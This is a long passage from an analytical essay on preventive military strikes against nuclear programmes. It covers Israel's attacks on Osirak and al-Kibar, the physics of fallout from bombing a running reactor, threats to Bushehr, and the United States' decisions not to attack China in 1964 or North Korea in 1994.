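Secrecy also affected the risk of retaliation. Israeli psychologists who had profiled Assad thought he might not retaliate if he could pretend that nothing important had been hit. Israeli officials called this a "zone of denial". A press report before the attack would have removed it, and Israel would have faced a better-defended target and a greater risk of war.

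Olmert had briefed the Americans early and made ministers and advisers sign secrecy agreements, but by September about 2,000 people knew, according to Doran. Oleson writes that as the knowledge spread, Israeli officials feared a leak and acted quickly. The events of the last few days fit this account. On 1 September an aide told the White House that preparations were almost complete. On 5 September the security cabinet approved the attack, with one abstention, and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Ashkenazi recommended attacking that night, and all three agreed.

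Oleson also repeats a report that a North Korean freighter reached Syria that September with uranium materials. Such a delivery would be an obvious reason for Israel to hurry, but the report is hard to rely on because neither Makovsky nor Shoval and Limor mention it in their accounts of the decision, and Syria is now known to have made the reactor's fuel domestically.

### The missing plants

American intelligence agencies had found no plant for making or reprocessing the reactor's fuel. Bush needed to show Congress and the public that Syria was working on a weapon, and a reprocessing plant would have been among the best evidence. One official at the 2008 briefing conceded that the project made no sense without a reprocessing plant.

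Israel's leaders were asking whether the reactor would soon be too dangerous to bomb, which didn't depend on whether Syria had a reprocessing plant. Syria would not have needed one until well after the reactor started up. The lack of a plant in 2007 meant that a Syrian bomb was still some way off, but that did not require Israel to change its timetable.

A reactor can't start without fuel, so the missing fuel plant should have mattered more to Israel. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis wondered whether the Americans had secretly concluded that Syria had no fuel and no prospect of getting any, which would have made waiting safe. But he did not see how anyone could be confident of that. Intelligence agencies had needed years to identify the reactor itself, and they might not have known where the plants were.

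Otherwise, Lewis argued, Bush's choice was hard to defend. The time to strike was before the reactor started operating, and waiting could have let it start if Israel had not destroyed it. Administration officials said they had considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force so that the reactor would never operate, and CIA officers later had a commemorative coin made with the motto "No core/No war". But an ultimatum delivered in late July would have reached Assad just as the last visible construction was ending. He would have needed to stall for only weeks or months, and once the reactor was running, the threat of force would have been much weaker.

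### What inspectors found

The IAEA took nearly two decades to settle the question of the reactor's fuel. Syria denied that it had built a reactor, blew up the ruins in October 2007 and put a new building on the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, when they collected particles of processed uranium that Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. The agency had not located the fuel by the time Syria's civil war began, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) commentary.

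Assad fell in December 2024, and in July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, about 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) reports that the agency also confirmed that Syria once had a fuel fabrication plant, and linked another site to "planned reprocessing activities".

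These findings strengthen Lewis's criticism. Syria had little reason to keep making fuel rods for a reactor that no longer existed, so it probably had much of the fuel by September 2007. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Syria did not depend on a foreign supplier who might have been persuaded to withhold fuel. The findings do not show that Syria was close to a weapon. The IAEA has not said that Syria ever ran a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

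### Where the participants disagree

The accounts differ on when Bush refused. Makovsky gives 13 July, Doran early July, and Shoval and Limor late July. They also differ on what he proposed instead. In Doran's version, Rice and Olmert were to hold a press conference and refer the reactor to the IAEA and the UN. A press conference would have ended the secrecy at once, while sending an envoy might have kept it for a few weeks.

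A more serious disagreement concerns Hayden's "low confidence". Cheney's memoir criticized his colleagues for passing up a strike. Other participants told the journalist Bob Woodward that Cheney had left out the CIA's months of work on the intelligence, and two of them recalled Bush rolling his eyes after Cheney made his case. Woodward also reported that Hayden had shaped his presentation to discourage an attack because the evidence was weak. Hayden himself wrote in 2011 that he had told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons program and that the CIA could think of no other use for it. At the 2008 briefing, an official whom Jeffrey Lewis took to be Hayden said that the phrase described how much evidence the agencies had and did not mean that they doubted the conclusion. These accounts are partly compatible, since Hayden could have believed the reactor was part of a weapons program and still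 not wanted Bush to start a war over it.

The accounts also disagree on whether Bush gave his approval. The officials in 2008 insisted that Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light". An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush had not given a red light either, and that Olmert "saw it as green".

### Why early September

Israel decided to act because of the photographs the Mossad found in March 2007. It had held suspicions for three years without acting, and Olmert made his decision within days of getting proof. With the same photographs in 2005, Israel might have had two years for diplomacy, but if the Mossad had found them only at the end of 2007, the reactor might already have been running.

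Israel had to attack before the reactor started up. It expected start-up within months, and after early August nobody outside Syria could tell when it would happen. Olmert spent the first four of the six months before the attack asking for American help and the last two preparing the army and persuading his cabinet, so Israel was not simply waiting for the reactor to near completion.

Israel had an opportunity to attack because Assad had left the site undefended, thinking nobody knew what it was. Some 2,000 people were in on the secret, and a leak could have alerted him at any time. By 5 September the army was ready and the cabinet had voted, so Ashkenazi saw no reason to risk a leak by waiting another day.

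## What fueling a reactor changes about the danger of bombing it

Begin and Olmert both treated a reactor's start-up as their deadline because they expected bombing it afterward to spread fallout. That danger comes from running the reactor, and it builds up over days and weeks, though some of it takes years.

### From fresh fuel to full power

The fresh uranium fuel first loaded into a reactor is only weakly radioactive, and workers can handle it without heavy shielding. Bombing a loaded reactor that had never run would scatter uranium, a toxic metal, around the site, but almost none of the fission products that make a running reactor dangerous. Osirak might have been a slight exception, because France said it would make the fresh fuel radioactive enough to require remote handling, according to a Congressional Research Service memo printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The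 Israeli Air Strike* (1981), the record of its hearings on the raid.

After first criticality, engineers usually keep the power very low while they test the core. Splitting atoms produces both the reactor's energy and its fission products, so a reactor tested at one kilowatt makes fission products 40,000 times more slowly than it would at 40 megawatts. The core accumulates a large amount of radioactive material only through sustained operation at high power.

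### A worked example

The Osirak research reactor's normal rating was 40 megawatts. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a reactor running steadily at that power splits about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ atoms per second.

Of the resulting fission products, iodine-131 and cesium-137 matter most for the public's long-term cancer risk, according to *Should Israel Close Dimona?*, a 2008 Arms Control Association study by former US State Department official Bennett Ramberg. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and collects in the thyroid. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and contaminates the ground. About 2.9 percent of uranium-235 fissions lead to iodine-131, and about 6.2 percent lead to cesium-137.

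Iodine-131 forms at a constant rate, but the more of it there is, the more decays each second. The amount therefore levels off when decay matches production. At that point, 0.029 × 1.25 × 10¹⁸ atoms decay each second, which is about 36 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ decays per second). After *t* days, the decay rate is 1 − 2^(−*t*/8.02) of that maximum.

Cesium-137 decays so slowly that nearly all of it remains after a year, so the amount in a reactor grows roughly in proportion to the energy the reactor has produced.

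| Time at 40 megawatts | Iodine-131 (petabecquerels) | Share of iodine maximum | Cesium-137 (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.0 | 8% | 0.005 |
| 8 days | 18.1 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 30 days | 33.5 | 93% | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 36.2 | 100% | 1.8 |

By the usual estimates, the 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of cesium-137. After a month, the example reactor would hold about 2 percent as much iodine as Chernobyl released, and about 0.2 percent as much cesium. The cesium would reach 2 percent only after a year, and only if all the fuel stayed in the core.

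Operators of a reactor of Osirak's type replace about a third of the fuel every three weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service memo. So the core would have held at most about 2.4 kilograms of fission products, or roughly two months' production at 40 megawatts, including about 0.3 petabecquerels of cesium-137. The spent fuel would have held more, and an attack could have hit that too if it was stored nearby.

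### Why inventory is not dose

These figures compare everything in one reactor with what escaped from another. Chernobyl's core held roughly 3,200 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 280 of cesium-137, so about half of the iodine and a third of the cesium escaped. An explosion had destroyed the reactor, which had no containment structure, and a fire carried material upward for days.

If bombs broke a reactor core into pieces, most of the radioactive material could stay in the rubble. Ramberg points out that scattering the fuel might even reduce the release by preventing a concentrated fire. But bombs could also drain the cooling water, and the fuel could then overheat and give off iodine and radioactive gases.

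The dose people receive depends on the wind, rain, their distance from the reactor, and what they eat and drink afterward. At Chernobyl, a faster response would have reduced the harm from the release. Many hours passed before the authorities gave nearby residents tablets to block radioactive iodine, and the delay increased the number of thyroid cancers. Children also drank contaminated milk.

### The argument over Baghdad

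Begin's warning could seem plausible in 1981. The Christian Science Monitor reported that unnamed "international scientists" had confirmed the danger. But the specialists who advised the Senate that month were much less worried.

Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that bombing Osirak in operation would have been "undesirable" but not nearly as bad as some press reports claimed. He guessed that the radioactivity would have spread 1,000 feet, but called this "just a number out of the air". Baghdad was about 12 miles away, so his guess could have been too low by a factor of 60 without putting the city in danger.

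Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service examined the question more carefully in the memo, beginning with a worst case for Baghdad. In it, a bomb hits the core directly and vaporizes it, the heat lifts half of the fission products into a cloud, the wind blows toward Baghdad, and half of the cloud's contents fall evenly over the city. He argued that this was unlikely, because a direct hit was improbable and a conventional bomb probably could not vaporize the core's 744 fuel plates or lift the vapor high enough. He expected radioactive debris in the reactor building and for perhaps several hundred feet around it. That would endanger workers at the site, but he thought lethal exposure in Baghdad "most unlikely".

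Donnelly greatly underestimated the dose in his worst case because he assumed that a gram of fission products was about as radioactive as a gram of radium, which is about one curie. In the worked example, 2.4 kilograms of fission products contain about a million curies of iodine-131 alone. That is about 400 curies per gram, and other short-lived products would add much more. His conclusion therefore depends on the argument that bombs could not have produced the worst case.

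He also considered a near miss that drained the reactor's pool. He thought iodine and xenon would escape slowly and pose no noticeable risk to Baghdad, but he gave no calculation for this.

For his study of Dimona, Israel's plutonium reactor, Ramberg used a US Defense Department computer model to simulate a missile attack that breached the containment and set fire to the fuel. He based the radioactive release on the first day at Chernobyl, scaled down to Dimona's size. Dimona's true power is secret, so he ran the model at 26, 70 and 150 megawatts. In the simulation, most of the people exposed received no more radiation in the first 24 hours than they would normally get in a year from natural and medical sources. But many people were exposed, and with a winter wind toward the West Bank, the model predicted more than 600 additional cancers at 70 megawatts and more than 1,000 at 150.

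Osirak could also have run at 70 megawatts, although it was a pool reactor and Dimona is a heavy-water reactor. Baghdad was much closer to Osirak than Jerusalem is to Dimona (85 kilometers), so a similar release blowing toward Baghdad might have caused more cancers. A fire in a core that had run for weeks could plausibly have caused hundreds of cancers over the following decades, though none of this supports Begin's picture of massive lethal fallout. Kouts's figure of 1,000 feet applies to an attack that breaks the core apart without starting a fire.

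The fear of contamination was somewhat better founded at al-Kibar. Like Chernobyl's, its core was designed to contain a large amount of graphite, which can burn. The reactor was also close to the Euphrates.

### Reactors bombed since 1981

Later attacks provide little direct evidence about fallout, because the reactors were unfinished or had apparently been emptied first. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant during their war in the 1980s, when it was still under construction. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed a small research reactor at the Tuwaitha complex, where Osirak had stood. Ramberg writes that Iraq had already moved the radioactive material to safety and that no radiological harm resulted. The reactor's power was about 5 megawatts, so it would have held at most an eighth of the iodine in the worked example even if it had been running until the attack.

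A Times of Israel blog post by David Rodman calls the Gulf War the first time that attackers considered operating reactors fair targets. That can be true even if Iraq had removed the reactor's fuel, because the American planners may have thought it could still be fueled. If so, they accepted a risk that Begin had said no Israeli government could contemplate, although the risk was much smaller in this case because the reactor was small.

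On 19 June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's Khondab reactor, formerly called Arak, which had never operated. The IAEA said the reactor contained no nuclear material and the attack had no radiological effects. Ramberg had predicted in 2008 that an attack before start-up would have none.

Israel also attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz that month. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) noted that no radiation leaks had been reported by then. An enrichment plant holds uranium, which can be a serious chemical hazard as hexafluoride gas, but it has no reactor core where fission products build up. The risk of fallout therefore doesn't set a deadline for attacking centrifuges.

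### Bushehr in wartime

Bushehr, which Iran fueled in 2010, is a much more dangerous target. To generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, it produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, 75 times the power in the worked example. After a month at full power it would hold about 2,500 petabecquerels of iodine-131, more than Chernobyl released. Ramberg thought destroying it could cause a release approaching Chernobyl's, although the prevailing winds would carry the worst of the plume over the Gulf and thinly populated parts of Iran.

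Sokolski (2025) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors and the Next War* that Israel could disable the Bushehr plant with precise strikes without necessarily releasing radiation. In his worst case, hundreds of thousands of Iranians might have to leave their homes. The danger extends to countries that are not fighting Iran. Gulf leaders have said they fear contamination, and Bushehr is closer to Kuwait City, Doha and Abu Dhabi than to Tehran, according to dpa-AFX's *Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant Hit With Projectile* (2026).

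In June 2025 an Israeli military spokesman said Israel had struck Bushehr, but the military soon called the statement a mistake. The reports from the 2026 war are more serious, though hard to verify. One evening in March, a projectile hit the plant's grounds. AP's *What to know about Iran’s Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026) quotes the head of Rosatom, the Russian company that runs the plant, as saying that it struck close to the operating reactor and that radiation levels were normal. Grossi said the damage seemed to come from a drone and did not look very significant. No independent expert had seen the damage, and neither Iran nor Russia published pictures. About a week later, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atac riscant în Iran*, Iran reported that a second projectile had hit inside the plant without causing damage.

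Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) quotes a provincial official saying that the United States had attacked the perimeter of the Bushehr plant on 9 July. Grossi said the next day that the IAEA had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, only strikes nearby, according to Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026). A week later, Iran's state broadcaster rejected an Al Jazeera report that American strikes had damaged the plant, according to Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026). Iran and Russia had reasons to publicize a threat to the plant, so their statements that it was undamaged are more believable than their accounts of who fired at it.

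A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations such as Bushehr when an attack could cause severe civilian losses. But the protocol has exceptions and does not cover research reactors such as Osirak, and Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified it.

### How firm the deadline was

Radioactive material builds up gradually once a reactor starts, so there is no particular day on which bombing it becomes unacceptable on physical grounds. This weakens Begin's answer to Mordechai Gur, who said Israel could have attacked after the election of 30 June 1981. Even if Osirak had started on 1 July, the earliest date anyone expected, and gone straight to 40 megawatts, by Sunday 5 July it would have held less than a third of its maximum iodine and hardly any cesium. With normal low-power testing, it would have held far less. Barak's argument in 2007 that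 a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates was also reasonable, because the reactor would have had to run for months before its cesium could cause decades of pollution.

A delay of months would have made bombing the reactor more dangerous, because cesium and other long-lived products keep accumulating in the fuel as the reactor runs. Israel therefore had good reason to attack before the reactor started rather than after it had run for half a year.

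Start-up could still be a real political deadline. Sensitive instruments can detect even a harmless release, and Israel would have had to persuade frightened people in Iraq or Syria that the traces were harmless just after bombing their country. After the Osirak raid, some American officials were unsure whether the reactor had started up and hurried to find out whether it was leaking, according to the Wilson Center. Ministers who wanted to avoid such a dispute had to attack before the reactor started. To use the extra days before a release would become dangerous, they would have needed to know when the reactor had started and how much power it had produced. Israel had no reliable way of finding that out at al-Kibar.

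## Attacks considered but not made: China in 1963–64 and North Korea from 1994

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. American officials had spent almost two years discussing how to prevent it, and the options included bombing, parachuting in saboteurs and attacking jointly with the Soviet Union. Thirty years later the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb North Korea's plutonium site at Yongbyon. The United States attacked neither country, and both later passed milestones that American presidents had said they could not accept.

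### Why the first test was the deadline

President John F. Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb from early in his presidency. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an adviser's recollection that Kennedy saw a Chinese test as "likely to be historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Bundy added that the United States should be prepared to act unless China gave up its program.

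China was still a long way from having missiles that could carry a warhead, so a first test would not have enabled it to attack the United States. Officials mainly feared the political damage. State Department planners expected a test to persuade many Asians that communism was "the wave of the future" and to push China's neighbors toward accommodation with Beijing. Others thought India and perhaps Japan would build bombs in response. Kennedy told the British prime minister that once China tested, the United States would have to resume its own tests, which could have ended the test ban he was negotiating with Moscow. A test would also weaken the legal case for an attack. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, pointed out that China would then be an "existing" nuclear power like France, so a treaty against new nuclear states would give little basis for action against it.

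Officials treated the test as a deadline because it would bring all these harms, even though China's plants would be no harder to bomb the day after. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, had a later deadline. After the test, he demanded an attack before China could deliver its weapons.

American planners also worried about the kind of deadline that Israel later faced at Osirak and al-Kibar. In the fall of 1963, a Nationalist crew under American direction tried to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou in northern China. The planners wanted to know whether the reactor was already hot, which would have ruled out an attack. The mission failed. The suspected reactor was actually a fuel plant that made a uranium compound used in enrichment.

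### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

China and the Soviet Union had been allies, but by 1963 they were quarreling openly, and Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese nuclear program. Kennedy hoped the Soviets would now work with him against it. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him in January that if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban, they could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

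The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were less hopeful. The Pentagon had asked them how to make China accept a test ban, and in April they replied with a long list of measures, including sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants and a nuclear strike on one Chinese target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, advised that overt force was "unrealistic", because China might sign under pressure and then break its promise. He thought that whether air strikes led to escalation or to quick Chinese acquiescence might depend on Soviet cooperation, but the chiefs doubted that the Soviets would cooperate.

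Over lunch in May, Bundy nevertheless proposed a private exchange on the Chinese program to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany a share in a NATO nuclear force. Kennedy considered dropping that plan to win Soviet help, though his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. At about this time William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, mentioned an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) takes this to mean a bombing disguised as an accident, possibly arranged with Moscow, and notes that it would have been hard to stage one deep inside China. Foster later recalled Kennedy musing about sending an "anonymous airplane".

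Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. On the 15th Kennedy instructed him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Khrushchev was not interested. He argued that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because whoever lacked nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest". He also had reason to avoid the subject. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks with the Soviet party, and any leak about plotting with the Americans against a fellow communist state would have been very damaging.

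Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Bundy wrote in 1988 that the White House discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But there was real planning. On 31 July, four days after Harriman reported Khrushchev's refusal, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to the Chinese program. No document shows that Kennedy decided to attack, however.

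### The military options

The Joint Chiefs finished the plan in mid-December, three weeks after Kennedy's assassination. It required so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets instead. By then officials were also examining covert methods. In September 1963 Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, had come to Washington and asked for American transport and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to a place as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which he said had rested "more on hope than on realistic appraisals". Still, the two sides agreed to set up a joint planning group.

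Nobody on the civilian side had yet examined in detail whether an attack was a good idea. Robert Johnson got the job and completed his study in April 1964, after consulting the CIA and the Pentagon. He considered four methods of attack. Most of the study is still secret, so Burr and Richelson reconstruct the methods from later papers.

| Method of attack | Johnson's objection |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | It would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely |
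| Air attack by Nationalist China | The Nationalists lacked the means, and Washington could not hide its help |
| Ground attack by agents inside China | The United States had no such agents |
| A 100-man Nationalist sabotage team dropped by air | It could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

Johnson's larger objections applied to all four. In the conclusions, which the State Department later published, he estimated that an attack would at best put the plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. The United States could not be sure it had found every plant, so China might still test a bomb after a "successful" attack. Johnson asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort". China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

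He thought destroying the plants would remove India's and Japan's most immediate reason to build a bomb. But in an earlier study he had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and, as the National Security Archive notes, to value the bomb mostly as a deterrent against an attack on their territory. If that was right, preventing the bomb was not worth a serious risk of war. He made an exception for a case where China had attacked a neighbor first.

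### What Washington had wrong

From 1960 onward, American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had, and this belief shaped how they interpreted photographs. The 1963 intelligence estimate *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, published by the State Department, said that "the gaps in our information remain substantial" but still identified Baotou as a plutonium plant, apparently because it looked like a French one.

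China was in fact using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American officials knew about the plant but believed it was too small, with room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade material. Taiwan's intelligence services reported that it was running in 1963, but Washington seems to have ignored them. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in mid-January 1964. Johnson still described the plant as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" in a paper dated 1 June.

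This mistake led to a strange estimate on 26 August 1964. Satellite photographs from earlier that month showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, and the analysts concluded that it was a nuclear test site that could be ready in two months. But they expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China could not have enough plutonium until mid-1965 at the earliest. The supposed reactor at Baotou would need at least eighteen months after start-up to supply a bomb. The analysts noticed that it was odd to equip a test site so long before there was anything to test, and attributed this to uneven progress and poor transport.

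Not everyone accepted this. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would have put up the tower unless they were about to use it. He had also read an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. Two outside nuclear advisers, the brothers Albert and Richard Latter, warned the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists agreed that a test could come "at any time", but guessed that it would come within six to eight months. China tested the next day. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and the Atomic Energy Commission found uranium-235 in it, "to our surprise", as its chairman wrote in a diary entry reproduced in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001).

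The error mattered even more for choosing targets than for predicting the date. Johnson had thought that a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but that adding Lanzhou would make the operation much harder. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the bomb's actual source of uranium. By late summer, even a fully successful raid on both sites would probably have come too late to stop the first test, because workers at a third site, Jiuquan, had made the bomb's first nuclear parts in April and assembled a complete device on 19 August. Washington made its final decision four weeks later.

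### The decision of 15 September

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, McCone and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had lunch at the State Department. McCone wanted to send another U-2 over Lop Nur to find out when China would test. According to McCone's record of the lunch, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, Rusk said that the exact date was of no importance to him because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take if he knew it. McCone replied that they would surely do something, but he suggested only private messages, consultations with allies and leaks to the press.

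The four men agreed that letting the test happen would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about a joint warning, or even joint military action. President Lyndon Johnson approved all this the same day. The officials were not relying on the August estimate to conclude that they had more time. McCone had told Rusk three days earlier that a test looked imminent, and Dobrynin had said much the same to another American diplomat.

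Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the strongest case for attacking two days later, at a planning lunch on 17 September. He argued that his colleagues were thinking only about the next few years. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb fifteen years earlier, and its growing arsenal had since transformed American defense policy. China too might have crude intercontinental missiles in fifteen years. Rowen thought that a limited conventional air attack could destroy the two key plants and delay the program by two to five years.

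That was no better than Robert Johnson's own estimate of the delay. They disagreed about what the time was worth. Johnson answered that one attack would not be enough and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Others worried that the precedent might encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities. Several people at the lunch told Rowen that he had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for leaving China alone, and he cheerfully agreed.

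On 25 September Bundy put the question to Dobrynin again. The ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable and said it had "no importance" for either the Soviet Union or the United States.

The written record may be incomplete, though no attack took place. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said at the planning lunch that he had raised an attack several times at the White House and had been told to "keep his mouth shut". Robert Komer of Bundy's staff then wrote in his note to Bundy that if secret planning was under way, the best cover would be to say that the government had decided against an attack.

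### Why the United States left China alone

The lack of an ally only partly explains why the United States did not attack China. Kennedy wanted Soviet help, but after Khrushchev refused, Kennedy's officials went on to study attacks without the Soviets. Lyndon Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked unilateral attack ten days before the second Soviet refusal, which came from Dobrynin. That refusal ruled out joint action, the only kind they were still considering unless war broke out with China.

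Retaliation was a serious concern because the president was trying to fight in Vietnam without drawing China in, an aim he kept when he escalated the war in 1965. Doubtful intelligence was one of Robert Johnson's best arguments, and a better one than he realized, but the surviving accounts of the four officials' decision on 15 September do not mention it. Diplomacy was not a real alternative, since China was not negotiating with anyone about its program.

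The president was also seven weeks from an election, running as the candidate of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and is very unlikely to have wanted a war with China in October. But he authorized an approach to Moscow about possible joint military action, so the election alone had probably not ruled out an attack.

The best explanation for why the United States did not attack is that officials came to see a Chinese bomb as tolerable. Kennedy had called it intolerable before anyone had analyzed its likely effects. After Robert Johnson's first study, Komer told Bundy that there would be "less incentive" to attack if China was going to stay cautious. Rusk liked the study, and in May 1964 he sent President Lyndon Johnson a summary of Robert Johnson's work, including the conclusion that an attack was undesirable except in response to major Chinese aggression. Nobody knows how closely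 the president read it, or what Kennedy would have done with the same advice. Bundy, who served both presidents, complained that this analysis "defused the issue too much", but by September he too had accepted that the test would go ahead.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

In August 1969 the roles were reversed. After months of border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviets attacked China's nuclear facilities. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea, although Burr and Richelson cite one historian who argues that Nixon seriously considered giving tacit support. They leave open whether Moscow meant to attack or only to frighten Beijing into negotiations, which began that fall.

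### The fuel rods at Yongbyon

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. American officials estimated that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

The unloading destroyed evidence. IAEA inspectors suspected that North Korea had secretly removed fuel in 1989 and extracted enough plutonium for one or two bombs. They could have worked out how long the fuel had been in the reactor by measuring selected rods and recording where each had been in the core. But the North Koreans removed the rods quickly and didn't let the inspectors set any aside. In early June the agency's director, Hans Blix, reported that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

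Unloading also made the plutonium accessible. The rods had to cool in a pond for some months before North Korea could reprocess them in a nearby plant to separate the plutonium. As long as they stayed in the pond, the United States knew where the plutonium was. Once it was separated, a bomb's worth would be small enough to hide anywhere in the country. The unloading therefore set off the crisis, and any attack would have had to come before reprocessing.

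### The strike plan and Jimmy Carter's visit

William Perry, the secretary of defense, had the Pentagon prepare a plan to destroy the site with conventional precision weapons. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, later said the planners had concluded they could do this without sending a radioactive plume downwind. Israeli leaders ruled out bombing a hot reactor in both 1981 and 2007.

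This was partly because by June the rods were in the pond and the reactor had been off for at least a month, so more than nine-tenths of the iodine-131 had decayed, though the cesium-137 had hardly decayed at all. A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so fuel holding 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium would contain between three and four petabecquerels of cesium, about 4 percent of what Chernobyl released. Most of it would probably have stayed in the rubble. But the fuel was uranium metal in a magnesium-alloy casing, which can burn if water no longer covers it. Neither Perry nor Ashton Carter published the calculations behind their confidence.

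They were far more worried about the war that might follow. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and North Korea had said it would treat even UN sanctions as an act of war. In a 2002 article for *The Washington Post*, the two men wrote that they had expected to win such a war, but that it would kill thousands of American and tens of thousands of South Korean soldiers and create millions of refugees. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported in *The Two Koreas* that a military estimate given to President Bill Clinton that May put military casualties, including the wounded, at 52,000 Americans and 490,000 South Koreans in the first ninety days.

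Perry favored sanctions over an immediate strike. Because North Korea might respond to sanctions with force, he wanted to send more troops to South Korea first. On 16 June Clinton was meeting his advisers to choose among the options for reinforcement when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter, who had gone there as a private citizen, said that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the program and let the inspectors stay. He then announced this on CNN. The White House added the condition that North Korea neither reprocess the rods nor refuel the reactor, and North Korea accepted. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which the rods went into sealed cans under IAEA supervision in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

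The United States was still some way from bombing Yongbyon in 1994, since sanctions and reinforcements were to come first and Clinton never had to decide whether to attack. Of the explanations for restraint, the judgment that the threat was tolerable fits worst, because Perry and Ashton Carter wrote that they had been ready to risk war to stop the program. The intelligence was also good enough for a strike. Washington knew where the fuel rods were, though not whether North Korea had hidden plutonium from 1989. South Korea was an ally, but it would have suffered most in a war, and its president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton he would not support one. The harm a war would probably do gave Washington strong reason to want an alternative, and Jimmy Carter found one while the rods were still in the cooling pond.

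### Reprocessing, a first test and long-range missiles

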